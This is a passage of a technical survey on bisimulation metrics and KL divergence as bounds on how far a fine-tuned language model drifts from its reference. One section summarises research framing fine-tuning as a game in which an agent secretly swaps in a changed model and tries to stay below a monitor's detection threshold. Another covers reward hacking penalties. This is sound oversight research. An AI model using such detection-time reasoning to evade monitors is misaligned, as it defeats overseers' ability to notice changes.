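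As in the logic that Desharnais and colleagues used, a formula gives every state a number between 0 and 1. The simplest formulas are labels, which have the value 1 in states with that label and 0 elsewhere. Larger formulas combine smaller ones:

- "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts a value from 1.
- A formula can add or subtract a constant, with the result kept between 0 and 1.
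- $\text{next}(\varphi)$ is the average value of $\varphi$ after one step.
- The symbol $\mu$ lets a formula refer to itself, by taking the least fixed point.

Fatmi and colleagues use the following formula for the probability of ever reaching a state with the label "orange":

$$\mu V.\ \text{orange}\vee\text{next}(V).$$

To evaluate it, we start with $V=0$ in every state. The first round sets $V$ to 1 in the orange states. The second sets $V$ in every other state to the probability of reaching an orange state in one step. Each further round allows one more step, and the values converge to the probability of ever reaching an orange state. If "orange" means that the reply contains a phone number, this is the probability that the model reveals one.

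A formula's values at two states differ by at most the distance $\delta$ between those states, because none of the operations used to build formulas can push the difference above $\delta$. "Or", "and", "not" and constants never increase the largest difference between two values. For $\text{next}(\varphi)$, suppose that the values of $\varphi$ never differ by more than $\delta$. They are then valid scores for the lifting, so their averages after one step differ by at most the lifted distance. This equals $\delta$ when the two states have the same label. When their labels differ, $\delta$ is 1, and no two values can differ by more than that.

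Fatmi and colleagues describe how this saves work. Suppose two states are at distance 0.05, and we need the probability of reaching orange from each, with an error of at most 0.1. We can compute the probability for one state and use it for both. Similarly, if the reference model reveals a phone number in 2% of its replies to a prompt, and $\delta=0.01$, then the fine-tuned model does so in 1% to 3% of its replies.

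A small distance limits the difference between the two models' probabilities of giving a certain kind of answer, but not the ratio. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer once in a million replies, a distance of 0.01 still allows the fine-tuned model to give one in every hundred, which is 10,000 times as often. To rule out a rare harm, the distance has to be smaller than the probability of that harm the developer will accept.

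The logic can also express more than the probabilities of events. Take the two museum models from earlier, one of which begins with "Currently" and the other with "Happily" or "Sadly". Every final answer has the same probability under both. But consider the formula

$$\text{next}\big(\text{next}(\text{open})\vee\text{next}(\text{closed})\big),$$

which is the average probability, after one word, of the likelier answer. For the first model it is 1/2, since both answers are still equally likely. For the second it is 1, since the first word has settled the answer. The difference of 1/2 is exactly the bisimilarity distance between these models.

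Someone who cares only about the finished text can use total variation instead, which is never larger than $\delta$. Bian and Abate point out that a property with a time limit, such as "the reply gives a warning within 50 tokens", depends only on traces of that length. The total variation over the first 50 tokens therefore bounds how much the probability of that property can differ between the two models, even if they differ greatly after that.

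The guarantee extends to users who choose their messages. For models with actions, Chatterjee and colleagues let "next" take the best available action, so a formula can express the highest probability of an outcome that any strategy can achieve. Their metric allows different actions on the two sides, so it is never larger than the distance defined earlier, in which both models receive the same message. If the earlier distance is 0.01, the best strategy's chance of extracting a dangerous answer is at most 0.01 higher after fine-tuning than before. This bound covers only the permitted messages, and a distance averaged over prompts does not provide it for a rare prompt.

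### Telling the models apart

The third guarantee comes from Bian and Abate's guessing game, in which a fair coin decides which model answers. Any strategy for the observer amounts to choosing a set $A$ of responses for which to guess the fine-tuned model $p$ instead of the reference model $q$. The guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\,p(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-q(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(p(A)-q(A)\big).$$

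The best choice of $A$ is the set of responses that $p$ is more likely to write than $q$. The difference $p(A)-q(A)$ is then the total variation distance, which gives the earlier formula $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 TV$, and this is at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\delta$. If $\delta=0.01$, nobody can guess correctly more than 50.5% of the time, whatever their method or computing power.

This limit applies to a single response, and the observer can do much better with $n$ independent responses to the same prompt. If we couple each pair of responses separately, all $n$ pairs match with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, so the total variation between the two sets of responses is at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. For $\delta=0.01$ and 100 responses, this bound is 0.63, and the observer could be right up to 82% of the time.

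Whether the observer gets that far depends on how the models differ. Suppose two pairs of models are both at distance 0.01. In the first pair, 1% of the fine-tuned model's replies contain a phrase that the reference model never writes, and the observer can identify the model with 82% accuracy from 100 responses. In the second, one model says "Yes" 50% of the time and the other 51%. The observer's accuracy is then only about 54% after 100 responses, and it takes around 10,000 to reach 84%.

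### Differences that appear late

Discounting the label-based distance weakens all these guarantees for long responses. The discounted version, $\delta_\gamma$, multiplies the lifted distance by $\gamma$ at every step.

Now fix a coupling and follow two runs. Each step before they disagree multiplies the final result by $\gamma$. When they first show different labels, the value is 1 and nothing later counts. If this happens at step $T$, the runs contribute $\gamma^T$, and if it never happens they contribute nothing. *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains* states that the distance is the smallest average contribution that any step-by-step coupling can achieve:

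$$\delta_\gamma(s,t)=\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

A small distance can mean that every response has changed or that almost none has. If two models always write the same first 499 tokens and then always write different ones, their distance with $\gamma=0.99$ is $0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$. The distance is also about 0.007 if the models disagree on the first token in 0.7% of runs and agree completely in the rest.

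The same paper shows that the discounted distance does bound the difference in the probability of every event for a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is like a reader who has a 1% chance of giving up after each token, and so reads about 100 tokens on average. Such a reader reaches token 500 less than 1% of the time and would rarely notice the change. But someone who runs a program that the model wrote uses every token of it, so the discounted distance gives them no useful bound.

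Discounting is a bigger problem for models that reason at length before answering. If the answer begins at token 2,000, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a difference at that token a weight of about two billionths. Even giving token 500 half weight requires a discount factor of about 0.9986. There is little reason to discount within a single response, because the cap on length makes the undiscounted distance easy to define. A conversation with no limit on the number of turns may require a discount, but it can apply to each turn instead of each token.

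### What the labels and rewards leave out

Even without a discount, the distance depends on what the labels or rewards record. Suppose that a reference model always answers a certain prompt with the same program of 600 tokens, which passes all its tests. Here are four ways in which fine-tuning could change it, with the distance that results from three choices of metric:

| Change | Visible tokens, no discount | Visible tokens, $\gamma=0.99$ | Final test score, no discount |
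|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes "Sure!" before the program | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Token 500 creates a security hole that the tests miss | 1 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Token 500 creates a bug that fails the tests | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| The model computes the same probabilities in a different way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The metric on visible tokens treats a harmless "Sure!" as complete disagreement. It ignores everything after the first difference, so the distance would still be 1 if the program after "Sure!" were also insecure. With a discount, the metric wrongly ranks "Sure!" as the larger change, counting it about 150 times as much as the security hole.

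Coarser labels can remove the effect of paraphrase, as they did for the models that answered "No" and "Nope". But somebody then has to decide which differences are harmless. If a classifier assigns the labels, its mistakes cause errors in the distance. A classifier that doesn't recognise the security hole gives the insecure program the same label as the original, so the distance between them is zero.

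When Calo and colleagues compare two coupled runs, only differences in reward add to the distance, so a change that never affects the reward adds nothing. If the reward is a test score, the metric ignores an added "Sure!", but it also ignores a security hole that the tests don't catch.

Bisimulation metrics deliberately discard information that seems irrelevant to the task. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes them as a way to tell when two states are "similar for control". Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the example of a coffee-pouring robot, which should not be affected by the colour of the walls. They also warn that discarding such information could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations. It may also be the information that matters most to a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning has changed.

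Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the on-policy distance between any two states is at most

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{i,j}|r_i^{\pi}-r_j^{\pi}|,$$

where $r_i^{\pi}$ is the expected reward in state $i$. If every state earns the same reward under the policy, all the distances are zero, whatever else happens. They are concerned with robots that rarely receive any reward early in training, but the same problem arises when a model has become very good at a task. If two models pass every test, the test score can no longer tell them apart, even if one writes clear, secure programs and the other doesn't.

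Using several scores at once can detect changes that a single score would miss. The metric of Chatterjee and colleagues allows any number of observed variables and compares two states by the variable on which they differ most. A developer could combine a test score with a security scan and a check for private data. The distance would then respond to a change in any of the three, but not to a change in behaviour that affects none of them.

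The last row of the table shows a change that none of these metrics can detect. They depend only on probabilities, labels and rewards, so two networks that produce the same probabilities are at distance zero however differently they compute them. This is often what we want, since swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes a model's weights but not its behaviour. But the distance cannot show why a model gives a safe answer, and two models at distance zero may behave differently after the same further fine-tuning.

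If the labels record only the final answer, the distance also excludes differences in any reasoning the model writes before it. This reasoning is part of the output, so a developer can include those differences by changing the labels.

### What a large distance means

A large distance doesn't show that fine-tuning has done harm. The distance is symmetric, so a model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request is as far from its reference as one that has learned to comply. Small differences in wording also add up over a long response. If the next-token distributions differ by 0.01 in total variation at every step, two coupled runs of 500 tokens disagree somewhere with probability $1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993$, although a reader might find both models equally good. A distance near 1 means only that the earlier test results no longer carry over automatically and that the fine-tuned model needs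 its own tests.

Chatterjee and colleagues also study a one-sided distance, the *simulation metric*, which can separate some improvements from harms. The distance from one state to another limits how much less likely an outcome can be from the second state than from the first. For example, if an outcome has probability 0.8 from the first state and the one-sided distance is 0.3, its probability from the second state is at least 0.5.

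The one-sided distance is defined for processes with actions, so we can apply it to conversations in which the user chooses the messages. Let the labels record only whether the model has given a dangerous answer. Suppose that the reference model gives one on request and the fine-tuned model always refuses. Any labels a user can get from the fine-tuned model, they can also get from the reference model by asking for something harmless, so the distance from the fine-tuned model to the reference is 0. The distance in the other direction is 1, because a user can't get a dangerous answer from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had instead removed the refusals, the two distances would be swapped.

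## Comparison with KL divergence and other measures of drift

Most developers measure drift with KL divergence, which they can estimate from token probabilities that training software already computes. A small KL value limits how large the bisimilarity distance $\delta$ can be, but only weakly for long responses. KL can be arbitrarily large even when $\delta$ is small.

### How KL divergence works

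For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model $p$ from the reference model $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio is positive for responses that $p$ is more likely to write than $q$, and the sum averages it over $p$'s responses. KL is zero only if both models give every response the same probability, so when every token is visible, KL and $\delta$ are zero for the same pairs of models.

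The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and KL splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves this identity by induction on the number of tokens. In practice, Lambert estimates KL by sampling responses from the model under training, scoring each token under both models, and adding up the differences in log-probability. A token with probability 0.3 under $p$ and 0.1 under $q$ contributes $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. Some software reports the average per token, which is 500 times smaller than the sum for a response of 500 tokens. Here KL means the sum over the whole response.

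As a penalty, KL enters the training objective with a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" to the museum question with probability 0.1, and "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and "No" earns 0. The best policy then answers "Yes" with probability 0.23 if $\beta=1$ and more than 0.999 if $\beta=0.1$. According to Lambert, in the first paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, $\beta$ changed by up to 2% per update to keep KL near a target. Most recipes that still include the penalty use a small fixed $\beta$.

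KL is not a metric, because it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality. For the two museum models, which say "Yes" with probability 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.154 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. Suppose the reference model was itself fine-tuned from an older model that said "Yes" with probability 0.01. The KL is 0.144 for the earlier stage and 0.154 for the later one, a sum of 0.298, but the KL of the final model from the oldest is 0.778. The bisimilarity distances for the two stages are 0.09 and 0.20, and the distance between the oldest and final models is exactly their sum, 0.29. Adding up the drift from each stage therefore gives an upper bound on the total drift for $\delta$ but not for KL.

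### What a KL value implies for the bisimilarity distance

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Applying the inequality to whole responses bounds $TV$ directly. To bound $\delta$, we have to apply it token by token, because a step-by-step coupling can fail at any token.

Let $TV_t$ and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ compare the two next-token distributions at step $t$. The probability that two coupled runs ever separate is at most the sum of the probabilities that they separate at each step, which is a union bound. Since the runs are still together at a given prefix with at most the probability that $p$ writes it,

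$$\delta\le\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}TV_t\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t/2}\Big]\le\sqrt{\frac{N\cdot\mathrm{KL}}{2}}.$$

The middle step is Pinsker's inequality. The last step holds because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Beiglböck and Zona prove the same inequality for general random processes.

With $N=500$ and a KL of 0.001, the bound is $\sqrt{500\times 0.001/2}=0.5$. Guaranteeing $\delta\le 0.01$ at this length would require a KL of at most $4\times 10^{-7}$.

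The factor of $N$ reflects a real difference between $\delta$ and divergences over whole responses. Suppose the reference model picks each of 500 tokens by tossing a fair coin, and the fine-tuned model uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.501. KL over the whole response is then 0.001, and $\delta=1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39$, not far below the bound. Yet the total variation over whole responses is only about 0.018, so a reader of one response can hardly tell the models apart. The total variation is smaller than $\delta$ because a coupling of whole responses can match an extra head in one place with a missing head in another, which a token-by-token coupling cannot do.

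Pinsker's inequality gives no information about total variation once KL reaches 2. For larger values, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound still does:

$$TV\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

We can derive a similar bound for $\delta$ from the token-level formula. Written as an average over $p$'s responses, that formula is

$$1-\delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\prod_t\min\Big(1,\frac{q_t}{p_t}\Big)\Big].$$

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $1-\delta$ is at least $\exp(-A)$, where $A$ is the expected sum of the positive log-ratios $\log(p_t/q_t)$. This sum is larger than KL because it leaves out the negative log-ratios, but the excess at each token is at most $TV_t$. Using the bound above for the sum of the $TV_t$ gives

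$$\delta\le 1-\exp\Big(-\mathrm{KL}-\sqrt{N\cdot\mathrm{KL}/2}\Big).$$

The table shows all four bounds for $N=500$, with a dash where a bound exceeds 1.

| KL | $TV$, Pinsker | $TV$, Bretagnolle–Huber | $\delta$, square root | $\delta$, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | – | 0.796 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | – | 1.000 |
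| 5 | – | 0.997 | – | 1.000 |

KL is a reasonable guide for a developer who cares only about finished responses. A KL of 0.001 means the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 has changed by at most 0.022. KL is a much weaker guide to what happens when somebody intervenes halfway through a response.

### Changes that the two measures weigh differently

In each row below, a one-word answer becomes more or less likely, and $\delta$ is about 0.01.

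| Change from reference to fine-tuned model | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 51% | 0.0002 |
| From 1% to never | 0.010 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 |
| From never to 1% | infinite |

KL depends on ratios of probabilities, so it is better than $\delta$ at ruling out new rare harms. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million replies, a KL of at most 0.0002 allows that rate to rise to about 63 in a million, while a $\delta$ of 0.01 allows it to rise to one in a hundred.

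The usual direction of KL gives much less protection against losing a behaviour. If the reference model $q$ adds a safety warning to half its replies and the fine-tuned model $p$ never does, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ can be as low as $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, while $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL in this second direction, with the training data in place of $q$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that KL predicted forgetting, and Lambert's formula for their result also puts the original model first, so the KL usually logged as a penalty during training is not the one that predicted forgetting.

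KL between token distributions also doesn't depend on the states the tokens lead to. For the models that answer "No" and "Nope", KL is infinite, even though their bisimilarity distance is zero when the labels record only yes or no. We could compute KL between sequences of labels instead, but we would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that produce each sequence.

### Trust regions and total variation

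Some training methods limit how far each update moves the model, a limit called a *trust region*. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, does this using the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing it further out.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ratio is a poor measure of change when the vocabulary is large. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, so PPO blocks the update although very little probability has moved. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows although 0.19 has moved. Their method, DPPO, blocks an update when it moves away from the old policy and the total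 variation between the old and new next-token distributions exceeds a threshold. A similar version uses KL divergence instead. Comparing whole vocabularies takes too much memory, so DPPO normally compares only the probability of the sampled token, which gives a lower bound on the total variation. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well gave similar results.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%. Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, which cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a poorly rewarded response. Blocking only these updates kept training stable, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 did not. DPPO also learned faster and more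 stably than the baselines in larger runs on competition maths.

The theory behind DPPO uses the expected sum of token-level total variations, the quantity that bounded $\delta$ above. Training collapsed when the researchers replaced the probabilities from the sampling software with recomputed ones. However, the method measures change from the policy that generated the latest samples, not from the reference model, so a model can stay inside the trust region at every update and still end up far from its reference. If each update moves it by at most 0.01 in $\delta$, the triangle inequality gives no useful limit after 100 updates.

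A KL penalty to the reference would address this. However, Lambert and colleagues left it out when training a terminal agent called TMax, because they found that a small penalty lowered the reward, even though it made collapses less severe.

### Fine-tuning as a game of detection

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, interpret the KL penalty more concretely through a game between an agent and a monitor. The agent secretly replaces the reference model with a fine-tuned one and collects a reward for each response. The monitor reads the responses one by one and stops the deployment when it has enough evidence of a change. If the reference model has not been replaced, the probability that the monitor stops the deployment must be at most $\alpha$.

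The monitor's best test adds up the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities until the total passes $\log(1/\alpha)$. Each response adds KL on average, so for small $\alpha$ detection takes about

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

responses. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a KL of 0.001, that is about 3,000. The agent's total reward is the reward per response times this number, so the agent maximises expected reward divided by KL. Harris and colleagues show that the solution also maximises the usual objective with a KL penalty, for one particular coefficient $\beta^*$, the highest achievable reward per unit of KL. They find it by repeatedly halving an interval of candidate values and training a model at each midpoint.

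The two pairs of models from the guessing game both have $\delta=0.01$, but their detection times differ. For the pair that say "Yes" 50% and 51% of the time, KL is 0.0002, so the monitor needs about 15,000 responses. For the pair that differ by a new phrase in 1% of replies, KL is infinite, so the formula gives a detection time of zero, although in practice the phrase takes about 100 responses to appear.

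In an auditing experiment, Harris and colleagues rewarded models for longer completions of "Once upon a time", as a dishonest provider that charges by the token might do. The auditor knew the reward but not the provider's model, so it trained its own version to test against. For Llama-3.2-1B, the auditor's test needed an average of 4.4 to 6.6 responses to flag the provider's model, depending on how the researchers calibrated the reward. A test that mixed several candidate models needed 6.2 to 20.4. The auditor's test falsely flagged the reference model in 1% to 6% of trials, compared with 9% to 20% for the mixture test. For Qwen3-8B, the auditor's test needed an average of 1.08 responses.

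These fine-tuned models were therefore easy to detect. Maximising reward per unit of KL can still produce a large KL if the reward is high enough. The experiment also used only one prompt, and an auditor who doesn't know what the provider is optimising would find such models harder to detect.

### Low-rank adapters and KL drift

Developers can also limit drift by restricting how the weights change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, whose *rank* $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tested whether LoRA could replace the KL penalty. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems for 300 steps, with ranks from 4 to 128.

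KL from the reference model grew with LoRA rank, and was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. Removing the penalty barely changed average accuracy on the maths tests for Qwen and Llama, and raised Gemma's average on the school problems by 1.5 percentage points. In a separate comparison on Gemma, full fine-tuning ended with a reward of 3.0 with the penalty and zero without it. LoRA at rank 16 ended with a reward just below 4.0 in both cases, and its KL was about a tenth of that under full fine-tuning.

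Rottman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on KL that increases with rank, but only for a single-layer network trained on yes-or-no classification, which they offer as intuition for larger models. The bound depends on rank through the term $(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k)^2$, where $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, going from rank 4 to rank 128 increases this term by only 43%, so the size of the matrix matters more than the rank. The experiments used one random seed, and longer training could produce more drift at any rank, so a developer who uses LoRA still has to measure how far the model has moved.

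### Comparing the states that two policies visit

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that penalties on action probabilities can miss large changes in the states a policy reaches, because small changes in its actions can add up. They propose comparing *occupancy measures*, which give the share of discounted time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, a process starts in a good state and can leave it only for a bad state, where it stays forever. The reference policy leaves with probability 0.01 per step and the new policy with probability 0.02. The action probabilities differ by 0.01, and the KL at each step in the good state is only 0.004. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the share of time spent in the good state falls from 50% to 34%. The bisimilarity distance also reflects how the small differences accumulate. If the labels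 distinguish the two states, it satisfies $\delta=0.01+0.98\,\delta$, so $\delta=0.5$.

Their aim is to prevent *reward hacking*, in which training raises a proxy reward but lowers the true reward that the designer cares about. Suppose that the two rewards have correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. If training raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

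$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

standard deviations. Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, the average under the new policy of their ratio minus 1. It penalises large ratios much more heavily than KL does. With $\rho=0.8$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, the guaranteed gain is 0.5. With $\chi^2=4$ the bound is negative, so the true reward might have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no comparable guarantee is possible for a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, which includes KL.

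They tested the penalties in simulators, choosing the best coefficient for each. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training method | Blood glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −2.28 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 2.35 |
| KL on action probabilities | −73.4 | −1.33 | 6.33 |
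| $\chi^2$ on visited states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | 9.17 |

The advantage is large for glucose control, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

For text, though, comparing visited states with KL adds nothing to the token-level comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when each state can arise from only one sequence of actions, as with prefixes, the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the token-level KLs. They expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but that depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, a tool's output has the same probability under both models given the same transcript, so this probability cancels out of the log-ratio and the two are still equal. They can differ if the state omits some of the history,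 for example by recording only the current contents of a database.

Nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly for a large problem, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate the ratio of these measures. Their guarantee also excludes any policy that visits a state the reference never visits, even if that state is better.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) argue that a penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop real improvement, because a policy that improves on the reference must behave differently from it. In four small grid worlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the reward and a policy that did the intended task well. They checked whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above both of the others. With one way of turning the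 trained networks into policies, such a weight existed in every run for one grid world and in no runs for the other three. With another, the share of runs where such a weight existed ranged from 0% to 60% across the grid worlds.

In tomato watering, one of the four grid worlds, a suitable weight existed in at most 30% of runs, although Laidlaw and colleagues had improved on their reference policy in a version of the same task. The reference policies may explain the difference. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of the world without the opportunity to cheat. They also ranked finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty. Both results are consistent with the view that a penalty on drift works only when the reference policy already visits most of the states that a better policy would need.

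## Why approximate matching is not an equivalence relation

Real models almost never match exactly, so one can relax the definition of bisimulation to count two states as matching if they agree up to a small error. This relaxed relation is useful, but it isn't an equivalence relation, because A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

### Matching up to an error at each step

Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced the standard relaxed definition in 2008. Bian and Abate adapt it to labelled Markov chains. Take a symmetric relation $R$ between states, and let $R(T)$ be the set of all states related to some state in $T$. The relation is an *ε-bisimulation* if it meets three conditions:

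- $R(T)$ is measurable whenever $T$ is, so that it has a well-defined probability. This always holds when we can list the states one by one, as we can with prefixes.
- Related states have the same label.
- For any related states $s$ and $t$ and any set $T$, $\ \tau(t)(R(T))\ge\tau(s)(T)-\varepsilon$.

The third condition means that whatever $s$ does, $t$ does something related with almost the same probability. Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, require that some coupling of the two transition distributions lead to another related pair with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0$, this is exact bisimilarity.

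None of this work compares two language models, but the coupling form is easy to apply to them when every token is visible. If each prefix in one model is related to the same prefix in the other, the next prefixes are related only if both models generate the same token. The best coupling achieves this with probability 1 minus the total variation distance between the next-token distributions. The relation is therefore an $\varepsilon$-bisimulation exactly when this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every prefix.

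For a single prompt, the definition is slightly more lenient. Let $G$ be the set of tokens after which the two copies still match. The copies of $x$ are ε-bisimilar exactly when

$$\sum_{a\in G}\min\big(p(a\mid x),q(a\mid x)\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and both models begin with "Ahoy" with probability 0.005. They can behave completely differently after "Ahoy" and still match on the prompt, provided they agree closely everywhere else.

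### Small steps that add up

If $s$ matches $t$ within $\varepsilon_1$ and $t$ matches $u$ within $\varepsilon_2$, then $s$ matches $u$ within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. In general, this tolerance cannot be reduced. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a chain of states in which neighbours match closely but the two ends behave completely differently.

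We can restate their example with the museum question. Suppose the reference model never answers "Yes" and each new version raises the probability of "Yes" by 0.05. Each version is 0.05-bisimilar to the one before it, but the twentieth version always answers "Yes", which the reference model never does.

As with trust regions, approving each version because it is close to the previous one doesn't limit the total drift. Comparing every version with the original reference model does limit it, although two versions within 0.05 of the reference can still be 0.10 apart. Positive thresholds on $\delta$ or on total variation fail in the same way as ε-bisimulation, because only a distance threshold of zero is sure to give an equivalence relation.

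Grouping by a threshold also depends on where the grouping starts. Suppose a model writes a certain token with probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after three different prefixes, and each group contains the prefixes within 0.15 of its centre. A group centred on 0.5 contains all three, although the outer two are 0.2 apart. A group centred on either outer prefix leaves out the other.

Even if every pair in a group must be within the threshold, more than one grouping can be valid. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an example that uses the same three distributions in a small automaton. There are three valid groupings: all separate, 0.5 with 0.4, or 0.5 with 0.6. The simplified automaton has three states under the first two groupings and two under the third, and the threshold doesn't determine which grouping to use.

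### How the error grows with length

An ε-bisimulation limits the error at each step, but a developer usually cares about whole responses. Bian and Abate prove that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the total variation distance between their traces after $k$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Their proof is by induction. Suppose that, over $k-1$ steps, the probabilities of any event from two related states differ by at most $\eta=1-(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}$. Now split the first transitions of $s$ and $t$ into matching pieces, each of which leads to a related pair. At most $\varepsilon$ of the probability is left without a match, and the matched part adds an error of at most $\eta$. The total is at most

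$$\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta=1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Showing that a suitable split exists is the hard part, because a transition with probability 1/3 may have to match two with probability 1/6. Bian and Abate prove it using an extension of Hall's matching theorem. With visible tokens the split is obvious, because each token matches itself.

| Tolerance per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
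|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 over 500 tokens, the next-token distributions would have to agree within about 0.00002 at every prefix.

No smaller bound holds for all ε-bisimilar pairs. Suppose one model never writes a certain word, and another writes it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step but is otherwise the same. The probability that the word appears within $k$ steps is 0 for the first model and exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ for the second.

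However, the bound can be far too high for a particular pair. For the earlier models that tossed slightly different coins, it is 0.39, over 20 times the total variation between their responses. Bian and Abate also point out that two processes with identical traces may not be ε-bisimilar for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. This happens when one process tosses its coin a step later than the other.

The bound works best over a few steps. In a case study, Bian and Abate approximated a weather model with continuous humidity by one with 1,000 humidity levels. The two models were 0.001-bisimilar. The simplified model gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days in the next three. The theorem guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the original model's probability, and the actual error was 0.0004.

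If most responses are much shorter than the cap, their average length gives a better bound. Spork and colleagues describe a result by Haesaert and colleagues that the probabilities of ever reaching a goal differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled. This requires labels that mark the states from which the goal cannot be reached. Without them, one probability can be 0 and the other 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For visible tokens, the union bound used earlier for KL divergence gives a similar result, that $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected response length. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and an average of 50 tokens, $\delta$ is at most 0.05, even if the cap is 500.

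### A simpler definition that fails

It might seem enough to let the probabilities of moving into each class differ by up to $\varepsilon$, and several papers define approximate bisimulation in this way. Since an approximate relation has no classes, they use *closed* sets, which contain every state related to any of their members. For related states $s$ and $t$, the labels must agree and

$$|\tau(s)(A)-\tau(t)(A)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every closed set }A.$$

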